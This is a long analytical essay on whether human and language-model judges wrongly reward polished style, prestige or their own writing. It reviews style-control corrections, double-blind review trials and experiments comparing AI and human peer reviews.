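One advantage of this approach is that the website can publish rankings with and without the correction, using the same votes, so nobody has to decide in advance whether style should count. In a Latent Space podcast interview, *In the Arena*, Angelopoulos said of voters' biases that it is "not clear whether that's good or bad". *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) extends the method to a benchmark in which a language model picks the winners, and Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends it to emotional tone.

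Training is meant to change the verdict itself. Chen and colleagues describe one method, FairJudge, that trains a judge first to follow the criteria, then to ignore irrelevant cues, and finally to give consistent verdicts across judging formats.

Ji and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and train a separate module, SciStyleExtractor. The module identifies the style of a research idea, estimates how far it departs from neutral prose and adds an instruction for the judge, such as not to reward wordiness. During training, one copy of the judge receives the correct description of the style and another receives the module's prediction. The researchers adjust the module until the two copies give similar verdicts. Instead of hiding the style, this method draws the judge's attention to it. It assumes that a judge can discount a cue after a warning, which Kahneman and colleagues doubt that people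 can do.

*The cases for and against double-blind reviews* (Cox and Montgomerie, 2019) suggests a milder approach for peer review, in which journals could reveal every author and institution, and editors could monitor decisions for bias by gender, nationality or prestige and act to reduce it. The paper doesn't propose correcting individual scores with a formula.

Statistical adjustment assumes that the effect of style is separate from the effect of quality. Li and colleagues give an example where the two are linked. Showing the steps of a solution makes an answer both longer and better, so a correction for length may take away credit that the answer deserves. Angelopoulos says the method is valid "under certain conditions, not always verifiable ones".

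If researchers can measure and remove the bias, a correction estimated on one set of texts should work on new texts and topics. Restyling a model's answers shouldn't raise its place in the corrected ranking. A trained judge should also resist cues that weren't in its training.

### Leave style in

Some people argue that style is part of what makes a text good. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training models with human preferences, Nathan Lambert objects to critics who dismiss such training as "just style transfer". He writes that "style is intertwined with what the information is" and notes that retelling familiar stories can produce new bestsellers. By this argument, a judge should give style some weight even when it has complete information about the substance, because people have to read the result.

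Others defend style as evidence about things the judge can't check. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing about prose in general, says that "style earns trust" because readers who see care in the prose can expect care in work they can't see as easily (quoted in The Marginalian, 2014). Cox and Montgomerie make a similar argument about authors' identities in peer review, where they think "informative prior knowledge might well benefit the reviewing process". They also point out that reviewers need to know who the authors are to declare a conflict of interest.

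Hiding style could remove useful evidence, as the earlier example of 100 polished and 100 rough papers shows. A reviewer who can't check the science could reasonably estimate that a polished paper has a 70% chance of being sound and a rough one 40%. After style normalisation, the best estimate for every paper is 55%. But if the reviewer can check the science directly, polish adds no evidence about whether the paper is sound.

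This argument also holds only if careless authors find it harder to produce polished writing. If a language model polishes the rough papers, all 200 papers look alike and the estimate is again 55%. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) adds that if model reviewers reward a style, scientific writing will converge on it, which would disadvantage valuable but unconventional work.

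If style is useful evidence, well-written papers should contain fewer errors when independent experts check them, and hiding style should make verdicts less accurate. Judges should also favor polish less when they have the time and tools to check the work. If style is valuable in itself, readers should understand the preferred version better or finish it sooner.

Lambert defends some of the preferences that judges have, but he criticises models that gain high scores through "chattiness", meaning long answers full of lists, bold type and emojis. He approves of benchmarks that correct for length, because useful models that give shorter answers can then win.

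### Combining the views

The views conflict mostly when they concern the same cue, so a conference can hide authors' names and still reward good prose. NeurIPS does both, using double-blind review and a separate score for clarity.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, both hid differences in style and added structure when comparing ideas from researchers with ideas from a language model. They worried that people might "subtly signal quality research" by including more examples and implementation details. Because those details are partly substance, they asked everyone for them, using a template with fields for the method, the experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and a member of Si's team checked that the human ideas had kept their content. Human reviewers scored novelty, excitement, feasibility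 and expected effectiveness, gave a written reason for each score, and added an overall score.

Gunjal and colleagues combine structure with leaving style in, since their rubrics can include clarity but give it less weight than correctness. RULERS, another method that Chen and colleagues describe, combines structure with adjustment. The judge applies fixed criteria and cites evidence for each score, and a later correction brings the spread of scores into line with that of human scores.

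Other combinations make little sense. Normalising the style of every text first would leave SciStyleExtractor with almost nothing to describe, and correcting for length does little when all the texts are about equally long.

### What divides them

Whether a judge's style preference is a mistake depends on what the verdict is for. Soumik calls the models' preference for Markdown a bias because two human annotators barely shared it. If agreement with people is the standard, a preference for length might be correct in a chatbot ranking, since Lambert notes that average users often like longer, more complete answers. But readers' tastes can't settle whether a paper's conclusions are true. Chatbot Arena publishes two rankings, which lets the person choosing a model decide whether to treat the preference as a mistake.

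Style is harder to hide than names, because normalisation only replaces one style with another. Chae and colleagues avoided the problem by having models choose items from a shared list instead of writing, but a scientific paper has to be written. Mahbub and Feng point out that even without any clue from the style, a judge may recognise and favour its own answer because it agrees with that answer. Removing that preference completely would mean separating the verdict from the judge's beliefs about what is correct.

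The case for structured scoring depends on the judge scoring each criterion independently. Asking about one criterion at a time prevents an earlier score from influencing a later one, but the judge still reads the same polished text each time. If the polish raises every score, adding the scores counts the same impression several times. Raters at NeurIPS gave padded reviews higher scores on all four criteria, and Chen and colleagues accept that a model's faithful use of a rubric "cannot be assumed".

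Adjusting scores works only if the bias is stable enough to subtract. GPT-4o's verdicts favored formatting in mathematics and plain prose in fiction, so a single deduction for formatting would make its verdicts on fiction worse. A correction also covers only measured features. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports that models can't raise their corrected scores by changing length or Markdown, but its correction doesn't include confident wording. Replacing the judge with a newer model also means estimating the bias again.

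## Is a preference for polished writing a mistake?

A preference for polished writing can be right or wrong depending on what the score is for. Suppose two write-ups give the same correct proof, one clearly and one clumsily. A judge checking the proof should give both the same score, but a judge choosing one for a textbook should pick the clear one.

### Three reasons to score a polished text higher

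Style can be part of the quality that the score measures. Instructions for using a defibrillator are worse if nobody can follow them in time, even if every step is correct. Style can also be a clue to quality that the judge can't see, such as how carefully the authors ran an experiment. Otherwise style is noise, which neither helps the reader nor reveals anything about the substance.

A simple model separates these cases. Let S be the value of a text's substance, T the quality of its style, and w the weight that style deserves for the purpose at hand, so that the text is worth S + wT. The judge sees the style but only some of the substance, called O. The best score it can give is

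score = E[S | O, T] + wT,

where E[S | O, T] is the best estimate of the substance from everything the judge has seen. If the score should measure only correctness, w is zero. Polish can then raise the score only through the estimate, and only if polished texts tend to be sounder than rough texts with the same visible content. Any further increase is an error.

In experiments that rewrite a text without changing its content, a reviewer who sees only the polished version may reasonably use its style to guess at things it can't check. A judge that sees both versions side by side can't justify its preference this way, because both are equally correct. The Gemini and Claude models that chose Markdown in 2025 were therefore right only if the formatting made the answers better to read, and the two human annotators barely preferred it.

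### When polish stops being a clue

The earlier example had 100 polished papers, 70 of them sound, and 100 rough ones, 40 of them sound. A reviewer who can't check the science might call every polished paper sound and every rough one unsound. That rule is right about 65% of the papers, compared with 55% for calling everything sound. The table shows what happens when researchers who write rough papers start using a language model to polish their text, without changing the science.

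| Authors of rough papers who use a model | Sound among polished papers | Sound among rough papers | Right verdicts from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 of 100 (70%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 65% |
| Half, whether or not the paper is sound | 90 of 150 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60% |
| All | 110 of 200 (55%) | No rough papers left | 55% |
| 10 with sound papers and 50 with unsound ones | 80 of 160 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 45% |

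Polish becomes a weaker sign of a sound paper well before every author uses a model. In the last row, authors with unsound papers use the model more often, so polish becomes a sign of an unsound paper, and the reviewer would do better to trust the rough papers. A model judge that learned from older reviews to reward polish could keep rewarding it after it no longer indicates soundness.

Polish also matters less when the reviewer can check the work. Suppose nobody uses a model and the reviewer has a test of soundness that is right 90% of the time. A polished paper that passes has a 95% chance of being sound, and a rough one that passes has an 86% chance. If they fail, the chances are 21% and 7%. Polish is still somewhat informative, but the reviewer should now accept any paper that passes and reject any that fails, whether it is polished or rough.

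### Complex writing in 2.1 million preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a change of this kind in real papers. They collected 1.2 million preprints from arXiv, 676,000 from the social science archive SSRN and 221,000 from the biology archive bioRxiv, posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect the use of language models, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, learned how its word choice differed from the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

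They measured the complexity of the writing by reversing the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, whose standard formula is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 51, while a much more complex one, with 30 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word, scores about 16. The researchers measured the quality of preprints posted since 2023 by whether they had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

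More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of being in print among papers with no sign of a language model, but a lower chance among papers with signs of one. This reversal appeared in all three archives and remained after the researchers accounted for field and month of posting. They found the same pattern for promotional language, and also in 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference, where they measured quality by reviewers' scores.

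Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex model-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". However, both of their measures of quality depend on peer reviewers. If reviewers recognise and dislike typical model prose, they could produce the reversal even when the science is equally good. Complex prose may also have impressed reviewers of human-written papers, which could explain the positive link there even if the research was no better. An independent count of errors in the papers would help settle both questions.

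The detection method is also limited because it uses only abstracts and probably misses authors who heavily edit the model's text. The reversal may therefore reflect authors who paste in model text with little revision and who could be less careful in other ways. Authors also chose whether to use a model, so the study can't show that using one made papers worse. The data predate reasoning models, which may write differently.

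Complexity is also different from polish. The editors in the experiment by Feld and colleagues tried to make economics papers easier to follow, which would often make them less complex by the Flesch formula. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) found that, among more than 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, papers with clearer writing were more likely to be accepted. This is only a correlation, and an average over those years could hide a recent weakening of the link. So complex wording has probably lost its value as a clue to quality, but it is less certain that clear writing has.

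Reviewers can still tell papers apart when software writes all of them. *FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated research system and reports 282 human reviews of 140 of its papers. The overall rating followed the contribution score more closely than the soundness or presentation scores. But papers from a single system probably differ little in polish, so presentation would predict the rating poorly even if reviewers cared about it.

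Losing writing quality as a clue to a paper's merit has benefits as well as drawbacks. Fluent English partly reflects an author's first language, which is unrelated to the quality of the science. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers after they began using language models, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The researchers also warn that editors who can no longer rely on the writing may instead turn to authors' reputations and institutions, which would create a prestige bias.

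### Do models overvalue model prose?

A high win rate for model-written text doesn't prove bias, because the text may be better. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used human choices as a baseline. Models received 100 scientific papers without their abstracts and wrote a new abstract for each, of about the original length. Model judges then saw the human and model abstracts for the same paper and had to recommend one paper for a literature review. The judges were GPT-3.5, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and three open-weight models including Llama 3.1 70B. Research assistants made similar choices without knowing which text was model-written. The researchers repeated the comparison with product descriptions and film summaries.

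| Text written by GPT-4 | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% |

The size of the error for abstracts depends on the goal. If the goal is to pick the abstract that people prefer, the models chose GPT-4's version 17 percentage points too often. But the instruction was to recommend a paper, and both abstracts described the same one, so neither should have had an advantage. By that standard, the models chose GPT-4's version 28 points too often and people chose it 11 points too often.

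For product descriptions, the models mostly chose the text that people liked less, which is hard to defend as good taste in writing. But models and people chose film summaries written by GPT-3.5 at nearly the same rate, 56% for models and 57% for people.

The human baseline is weak because only 13 assistants took part, with six for each kind of text, and they were not scientists selecting papers for their own reviews. Each model wrote its abstract from the full paper and could have included different facts, so some of the preference may have been for content. The models are also old, so the results are weak evidence of how a judge from 2026 would choose.

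### When a model's reviews beat human ones

The same question arises in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a comparison that used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

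Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once under the human reviewers' guidelines with no external tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the model's review with the human one, both overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and communication. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

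GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review in 132 of the 134 pairs and gave inconsistent verdicts on the other two, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The article adds that one figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins. Claude's reviews had a win rate of at least 87% in every area. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing that a model had written one of the reviews, and together they chose Claude's in 26 of 30.

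#### Testing whether style explains the wins

King and Worthington recognised that GPT-5.5 might favour the way another model writes, so they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and repeated the comparison. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that Claude's reviews kept their advantage, both after this rewriting and among pairs of similar length. This suggests that style was not the whole explanation, but Turner doesn't say how large the advantage was after the rewriting, so it is unclear how much style contributed.

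In another check, King and Worthington gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript along with the two reviews. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred Claude's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. If GPT-5.5 had been using good writing as a clue to a review's accuracy, access to the manuscript should have made the writing matter less. The preference therefore probably rests on the reviews' content or on the quality of the writing itself.

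Rewriting also can't remove a preference for the kinds of criticism that models tend to make. The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, cites an objection by Baumann and colleagues that models think alike, which would give Claude an advantage with any model judge. The human editors provide some protection against this, but they had not read the manuscripts, so they could better judge whether a review was clear and seemed thorough than whether its criticisms were right. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects and that nearly all the papers were quantitative.

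The best evidence on correctness comes from a separate audit, which checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. Claims from the reviews Claude wrote without tools were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for claims from the human reviews. Polished writing affects an error count less than it affects an overall preference, so this result is harder to attribute to style. However, a lower error rate doesn't show that the claims were important.

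#### Fluent reviews and useful ones

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) examined why a model's review might look better than it is. They had GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-235B review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5's reviews of the conference papers averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human reviews.

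GPT-5's reviews of these papers mentioned 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised. A single human review mentioned 27% of those raised by the paper's other reviewers. But GPT-5 also raised more points, with a median of 36 per review compared with 11 for humans. Fichtl and colleagues therefore calculated how many human concerns each review would cover, on average, if its list were randomly cut to the length of an average human reviewer's. With that limit, GPT-5's coverage fell to about the human level.

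That correction may suit an editor with little time, but an author who wants to find every possible problem benefits from the longer list. Averaging over every selection also treats the model's points as if they were in random order. If a review lists its most serious criticisms first, the corrected figure understates its value to an editor who reads only the beginning.

A model can also write fluent criticism but give uninformative scores. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL gave the conference papers an average score of 7.9, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers, and their scores were almost uncorrelated with the human ones. GPT-5 also scored generously, averaging 6.8, but its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.62. Someone who judged these models by the detail in their reviews could easily overlook this difference.

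Fichtl and colleagues conclude that the model reviews contained generic criticism and uneven evidence, and that a single overall score can overestimate their quality. Generic criticism can still be detailed, since a request for another experiment can be very specific and apply to almost any paper. GPT-5's conference reviews scored higher than the human ones on a measure of how fine-grained the text was, and they proposed an action for every weakness, whereas human reviewers did so for 69% of weaknesses.

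Newer models may review papers thoroughly but focus on the wrong things. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Jiang, 2026) examined 2,000 papers from four conferences and found that recent GPT and Claude models took about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The models often criticized technical details that were not central to the paper. These criticisms may well be correct, so a review could have a low error rate and still not be very useful.

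Authors have made similar complaints. Heng Li notes that authors in the AAAI conference's trial of model reviews named nitpicking, verbosity and weak judgement of the big picture as the main weaknesses. He also describes a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The authors who gave these ratings seem to have judged how well a review was written separately from how much it helped. King and Worthington did not measure whether either kind of review led to better papers, so their study can't show which was more useful.

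### Which preferences are errors

The table applies the two purposes to the preferences found so far, assuming the judge can see enough of the substance to assess it.

| Preference | Score for correctness | Score for usefulness to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prose over clumsy prose | Error | Justified if it helps readers |
| Padding over the same points in fewer words | Error | Error |
| Markdown over the same answer in plain prose | Error | Error where it goes beyond readers' own preference |
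| Model-written text over human text with the same content | Error | Error where it goes beyond readers' own preference |
| Bold wording over hedged wording | Error unless the evidence supports the bolder claim | Error if it misleads readers |

Whether economists are mistaken to rate edited papers higher depends on what the ratings are for, so their purpose has to be explicit. If conference organizers want talks that their audience can follow, the higher ratings may be reasonable. If the ratings should measure only whether the research is sound, they are a mistake, unless the editing helped the economists understand the research.

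Hedging needs a different standard because a hedge can be part of the claim. A judge of correctness should prefer whichever wording fits the evidence. The experiment on hedged papers did not test the model reviewers against that standard, so it doesn't show that their whole penalty for hedging was an error.

When the judge can't check the substance, rewarding polish is defensible only if polished papers are still sounder than rough ones. Kusumegi and colleagues give good reason to doubt this for complex or promotional wording in papers written with a language model. Nobody has yet shown whether clearly written papers are still sounder. A conference could find out by having experts look for errors in a random sample of its current submissions and comparing the results with separate ratings of the prose. It would have to repeat this as authors' use of models changed.

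## Hiding names and style from the judge

Journals and conferences have run randomised trials of hiding authors' names from reviewers. Experiments on hiding style are much rarer, and most use models as the judges.

### Trials with submitted papers

Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who either saw the authors' names or did not. Without the names, reviewers were more critical and the journal accepted fewer papers. The effect did not differ significantly between male and female authors.

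When names were hidden, acceptance rates fell for authors at universities just below the top and for those outside academia. Authors at the most prestigious universities did about as well whether or not their names were hidden, as did those at low-ranked universities and colleges. Papers from the top universities may have been strong enough to be accepted without their authors' names, or reviewers may have recognised the authors anyway.

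The journal adopted double-blind review after the trial. Its editor, Orley Ashenfelter, believed the board voted for the change because hiding names affected which papers the journal published, even though the findings about bias were ambiguous (quoted in Laband, *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*).

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the reviewers of a web search conference into two halves and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one half. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each half.

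The two halves gave similar scores on average, but reviewers who saw the names were more favourable to prestigious authors. The odds of a positive score were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for one from a top-50 university and 2.10 times as high for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper with a 30% chance of a positive score, these multipliers would raise the chance to 41%, 40% and 47%.

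These estimates may be too high, because the reviewers had some choice over which papers they received. Those who saw the names asked for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for the others, and favored papers from top universities and companies. Some of them may have received a paper because they already admired its authors' work.

The adjustment for quality is also incomplete. Tomkins and colleagues used the two double-blind reviews to estimate how good each paper was, but two such reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.38, so a little over half of the variation in their average is signal and the rest is noise. If famous authors write better papers, the adjustment removes only part of that difference, and the remainder shows up as an effect of fame.

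### The *Functional Ecology* trial

Fox, Meyer and Aimé (2023), in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, ran a trial of similar size to Blank's at an ecology journal. All authors had to submit papers without identifying details, and the journal then added a title page with the authors' names to a random half. Between 2019 and 2022, it received 3,739 submissions and sent 1,432 to reviewers.

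Anonymous papers received lower ratings on average, and editors were less likely to invite the authors to revise or resubmit them. Papers did worse without names when the first author came from a country with high income and development or high English proficiency. Papers with first authors from other countries did about equally well with and without names. Hiding names did not change the difference between men and women, and women's papers did as well as men's or slightly better in both cases.

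When reviewers didn't know who the authors were, papers from richer and poorer countries had similar outcomes. The reviewers still read each author's English, so if unconventional English had hurt a paper's chances much, some gap should have remained. However, editors had already rejected most submissions and were more likely to send reviewers papers from richer or English-speaking countries. The papers from elsewhere that reached reviewers may therefore have been unusually strong or well written.

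According to Fox, anonymity also made reviewers easier to recruit, which shortened the average time to a decision by about 3.5 days. The journal's owner announced in the British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* that it would make double-blind review mandatory, first at *Functional Ecology* and then at its other journals.

Hilda Bastian, who has held editorial roles at several journals, criticises the trial in PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*. She found no protocol or analysis plan from before the trial. The trial ran for three years instead of the planned two, and without a protocol, readers can't rule out that the researchers looked at the early results before extending it. All three researchers were also editors at the journal, and they published the results there.

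Bastian's other main objection is that the researchers counted both invitations to revise and rejections that allowed resubmission as successes. The journal eventually publishes nearly all papers in the first group, but the second group's prospects are less certain. One result about prestige was statistically significant only when the two groups were combined. The researchers also didn't follow the papers to publication. Bastian accepts that hiding names appeared to reduce prestige bias after the first round of review, but she is unsure by how much.

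She also notes that most of the ten journal trials she lists, including three large ones in medicine, showed no effect of hiding names. Her list leaves out Blank's trial, which had slightly more papers than the ecology trial and found an effect. The results may differ because medicine differs from other fields, but two trials outside medicine are too few to establish that.

Hiding names from reviewers leaves any bias among editors in place. *Editors are biased too* (Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the *Functional Ecology* data and tried to separate editors' decisions from reviewers' bias and paper quality. Among papers with high reviewer scores, editors were more likely to invite a revision or resubmission if the first author was a man from a very highly developed country. Srivastava and colleagues propose hiding authors' names from editors too.

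### Redacted grant applications

Identity is harder to hide in grant applications, because they describe the applicants' earlier work and where they will do the research. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) tested redaction on 1,200 applications that the US National Institutes of Health had already reviewed. Black scientists had led 400 of them and White scientists 800. Half of the White scientists' applications matched the Black scientists' on earlier scores, field, career stage and other characteristics. Six new reviewers scored each application, three in its original form and three with the applicant's identity and institution redacted.

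In the original format, the matched White applicants averaged 3.9 and the Black applicants 4.1 on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. With redaction, the gap fell from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations because White applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores did not change. The planned test of whether redaction affected the two groups differently was not significant (p = 0.17), so chance could explain the narrowing.

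One possible explanation is a halo effect from a respected name or institution. Another is that the applicants wrote for reviewers who would know their identities. An applicant with a strong record may build the case around it, so redaction would leave gaps in the argument. Proposals written to be anonymous from the start would help separate these explanations.

Having applicants write anonymously would also save staff from redacting applications. Each one took two to eight hours to redact and another two to four to check. Taffe (2021), in *Blinding peer review*, puts the number of NIH applications at about 55,000 a year, so redacting and checking them all would take between 220,000 and 660,000 hours.

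Hiding names lowered the favoured group's scores in both the ecology and NIH experiments without raising the other group's. The other group can still benefit if a funder has a fixed budget, because it supports the highest-ranked applications. But a journal that accepts everything above a fixed score may accept fewer papers.

Harsher reviews don't always lead to more rejections, however. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* (Parmanne, Laajava and colleagues, 2023) compared reviews at the *Finnish Medical Journal* before and after it began hiding names in 2017. The share that recommended acceptance or only minor revision fell from 73% to 59%, yet the journal published 91% of the papers from the earlier period and 92% of those from the later one. Other changes over time could have affected the reviews, but Parmanne and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis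 of 11 randomised trials in which reviewers recommended acceptance 14.2% of the time without names and 19.0% with them.

### Why optional blinding helps little

Some journals let authors decide whether reviewers see their names. McGillivray and De Ranieri (2018), in *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model*, examined 128,454 submissions to 25 journals that offered this choice. Authors chose double-blind review for only 12% of new submissions. The share was 32% in India and 22% in China, but 7% in the United States and 5% in Germany.

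Authors at the most prestigious universities were also the least likely to hide their names. The table groups authors by their university's world ranking and shows how often editors sent their papers to reviewers.

| University's world rank | Chose double-blind | Sent to reviewers, double-blind | Sent to reviewers, single-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4% | 14% | 38% |
| 11–100 | 8% | 13% | 26% |
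| Below 100 | 13% | 8% | 19% |

These choices fit Fox's argument against optional anonymity. Optional anonymity protects less prestigious authors from a direct penalty, but they still compete with papers whose famous authors are named.

Double-blind papers did much worse at every level of prestige, but hiding names can't explain the difference in the table, because editors made these decisions before outside review and knew the authors' names under both systems. Authors may have chosen double-blind review for weaker papers, or editors may have treated the choice as a bad sign. McGillivray and De Ranieri had no independent measure of paper quality to distinguish these explanations.

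Papers that reached reviewers also fared worse without names, with 25% accepted compared with 44% of single-blind papers. The loss of a prestigious name could have contributed at this stage. A mandatory policy avoids the problem of interpreting authors' choices, because authors don't decide whether to hide their names.

### When the judge recognises the author

Removing the author's name from a text doesn't always hide who wrote it. The table shows how often people, a computer program and a language model recognised who wrote anonymous texts. The rates aren't directly comparable, because some include partly correct guesses and others only exact identifications.

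| Judge and text | Recognition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *Functional Ecology* reviewers, anonymous papers | About 60% knew or suspected the authors, and 90% of guesses were at least partly right | Fox |
| *BMJ* reviewers in a 1998 trial, anonymous papers | 42% identified the authors | PLOS Blogs |
| NIH reviewers, redacted applications | 21.6% named the applicant or research group | Nakamura and colleagues |
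| Computer program, academic papers | 40–50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier papers | Tomkins and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini, published *PNAS* papers | Named the authors of 6 out of 10 | Howell and colleagues |

The ecology reviewers said they had identified the authors from the study's location, species, methods and references. Few had seen a version with names on it. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* makes a similar point about grant applications, where specialised topics and self-citations reveal the applicant's identity. Editors can replace names in citations with numbers, as an editorial in Oikos' *View from the editor's desk* recommends, but they can't remove the species or method without removing part of the science.

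Blinding can seem less effective than it would be if reviewers never recognized who wrote a paper. In the ecology trial, about 54% of reviewers of anonymous papers guessed at least partly right (90% of the 60% who guessed). Suppose a name adds one point to the score from any reviewer who knows it. If 54% of reviewers still know the name when it is hidden, hiding it lowers the average score by 0.46 points.

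However, a correct guess may have less effect than a name on the title page, because the reviewer can't be sure of it. When Nakamura and colleagues removed the reviews by reviewers who had correctly identified the applicant, the results barely changed, so leaked identities are less likely to explain the weak effect of redaction.

Some authors are also easier to identify than others. NIH reviewers identified 26.6% of the randomly selected White applicants and 18.9% of the Black applicants. The computer program was most accurate with prolific authors. Blinding may therefore work least well for established researchers, who have the most to gain from being recognized.

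In 2011, the American Economic Association announced it would end double-blind review, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain. Anonymity also hid information from reviewers that could reveal an author's conflicts of interest. But even imperfect anonymity changed the outcomes in the ecology trial.

### What a model remembers

A language model's training data may include a paper and its authors' names. In the test by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had no internet access, and the journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended. The researchers attribute its correct answers to preprints, working papers and news coverage that appeared earlier. Deleting the names from the submitted file did not change what the model had already learned.

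Howell and colleagues solved the problem by rewording the titles and abstracts, but a conference would have difficulty doing this to real submissions. The model would be judging text that the authors hadn't written, and a later model might recognise the paper again. A model could also associate a topic with a famous laboratory without identifying the authors. If it can search the web, as the AAAI conference's review system could, it might find a preprint that names the authors, even if the paper is too recent to be in its training data.

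Recognising an author doesn't necessarily bias a model's review. Even giving GPT-4o-mini the author's name barely changed its average scores, so remembering the name itself probably had little effect. The risk of bias may be greater with the 2026 models that responded more strongly to descriptions of famous researchers.

Unlike people, models normally keep no memory between requests, so the same model can review a paper repeatedly, with and without names. Howell and colleagues made sure the model kept no memory by connecting to it directly, without a user account that might store earlier conversations.

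A conference could audit its own model reviewer by having it score each paper several times without names and several times with invented authors from different universities. A consistent difference would show that the names affected the scores. The conference could then use only the anonymous scores. If the model recognised an author from the text, the audit would not detect the effect, because every version contains the same text.

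### Making a model's own answer harder to recognise

Formatting is the easiest part of style to remove, since a program can strip headings, bullet points and bold type without changing the words. None of the nine debiasing strategies that Soumik compared did this, although he argues that people who run benchmarks need evidence on whether to do it. Removing the formatting from his test pairs would almost certainly reduce the judges' preference for Markdown, but it is less clear whether they would then make better choices between answers with different content.

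The most informative experiments on hiding style concern self-preference. Mahbub and Feng had five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek-V3, answer multiple-choice questions about long passages, explain their answers, and act as judges. They focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. There, judges were more likely to choose their own wrong answer if they could recognise it as theirs (a correlation of 0.63).

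Researchers used a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, to replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise their own answer and more likely to choose the correct answer. People who compared 500 examples rated the original and altered versions as equally good. The change also had less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so a decline in quality can't explain most of the result.

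These results don't show that the judges became more accurate overall. Choosing its own answer less often makes a judge more accurate in pairs where that answer is wrong, but would make it less accurate in pairs where that answer is right. A full test would need to report accuracy on both kinds of pairs.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives another reason for caution. It corrected the same kind of data for ordinary judging errors, which changing a few words can't fix. Llama 4 Scout's apparent self-preference fell from 25–53%, depending on the competing model, to 6–8%. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it fell below zero.

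Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Judges became better at recognising their own answers and more likely to choose them when those answers were wrong. The researchers had expected this more thorough disguise to work better.

Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that, without differences in style, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. The paraphrases may also have weakened the explanation in the competing answer, which would affect the judges' choices in the same way.

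Another test separated style from agreement by pairing each model's answer with the other model's explanation. The three stronger judges were more likely to accept the competing, correct answer when it came with an explanation they had written themselves. Style therefore still influenced them, even when it conflicted with their original answer. The two weaker judges did not show this pattern.

The researchers also tried restyling computer code, where it is easier to check that the substance hasn't changed. They rewrote solutions by two Llama models in a different programming style and kept only versions that gave the same results on every test, a check that has no equivalent for scientific prose. The judges recognised their own restyled code less often, and when their own solution was wrong, they chose the correct one more often.

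### Rewriting every text in one style

Style normalisation rewrites every text, so it doesn't single out the judge's own. Si and colleagues used it on research ideas, but they did not set out to measure how much it reduced bias.

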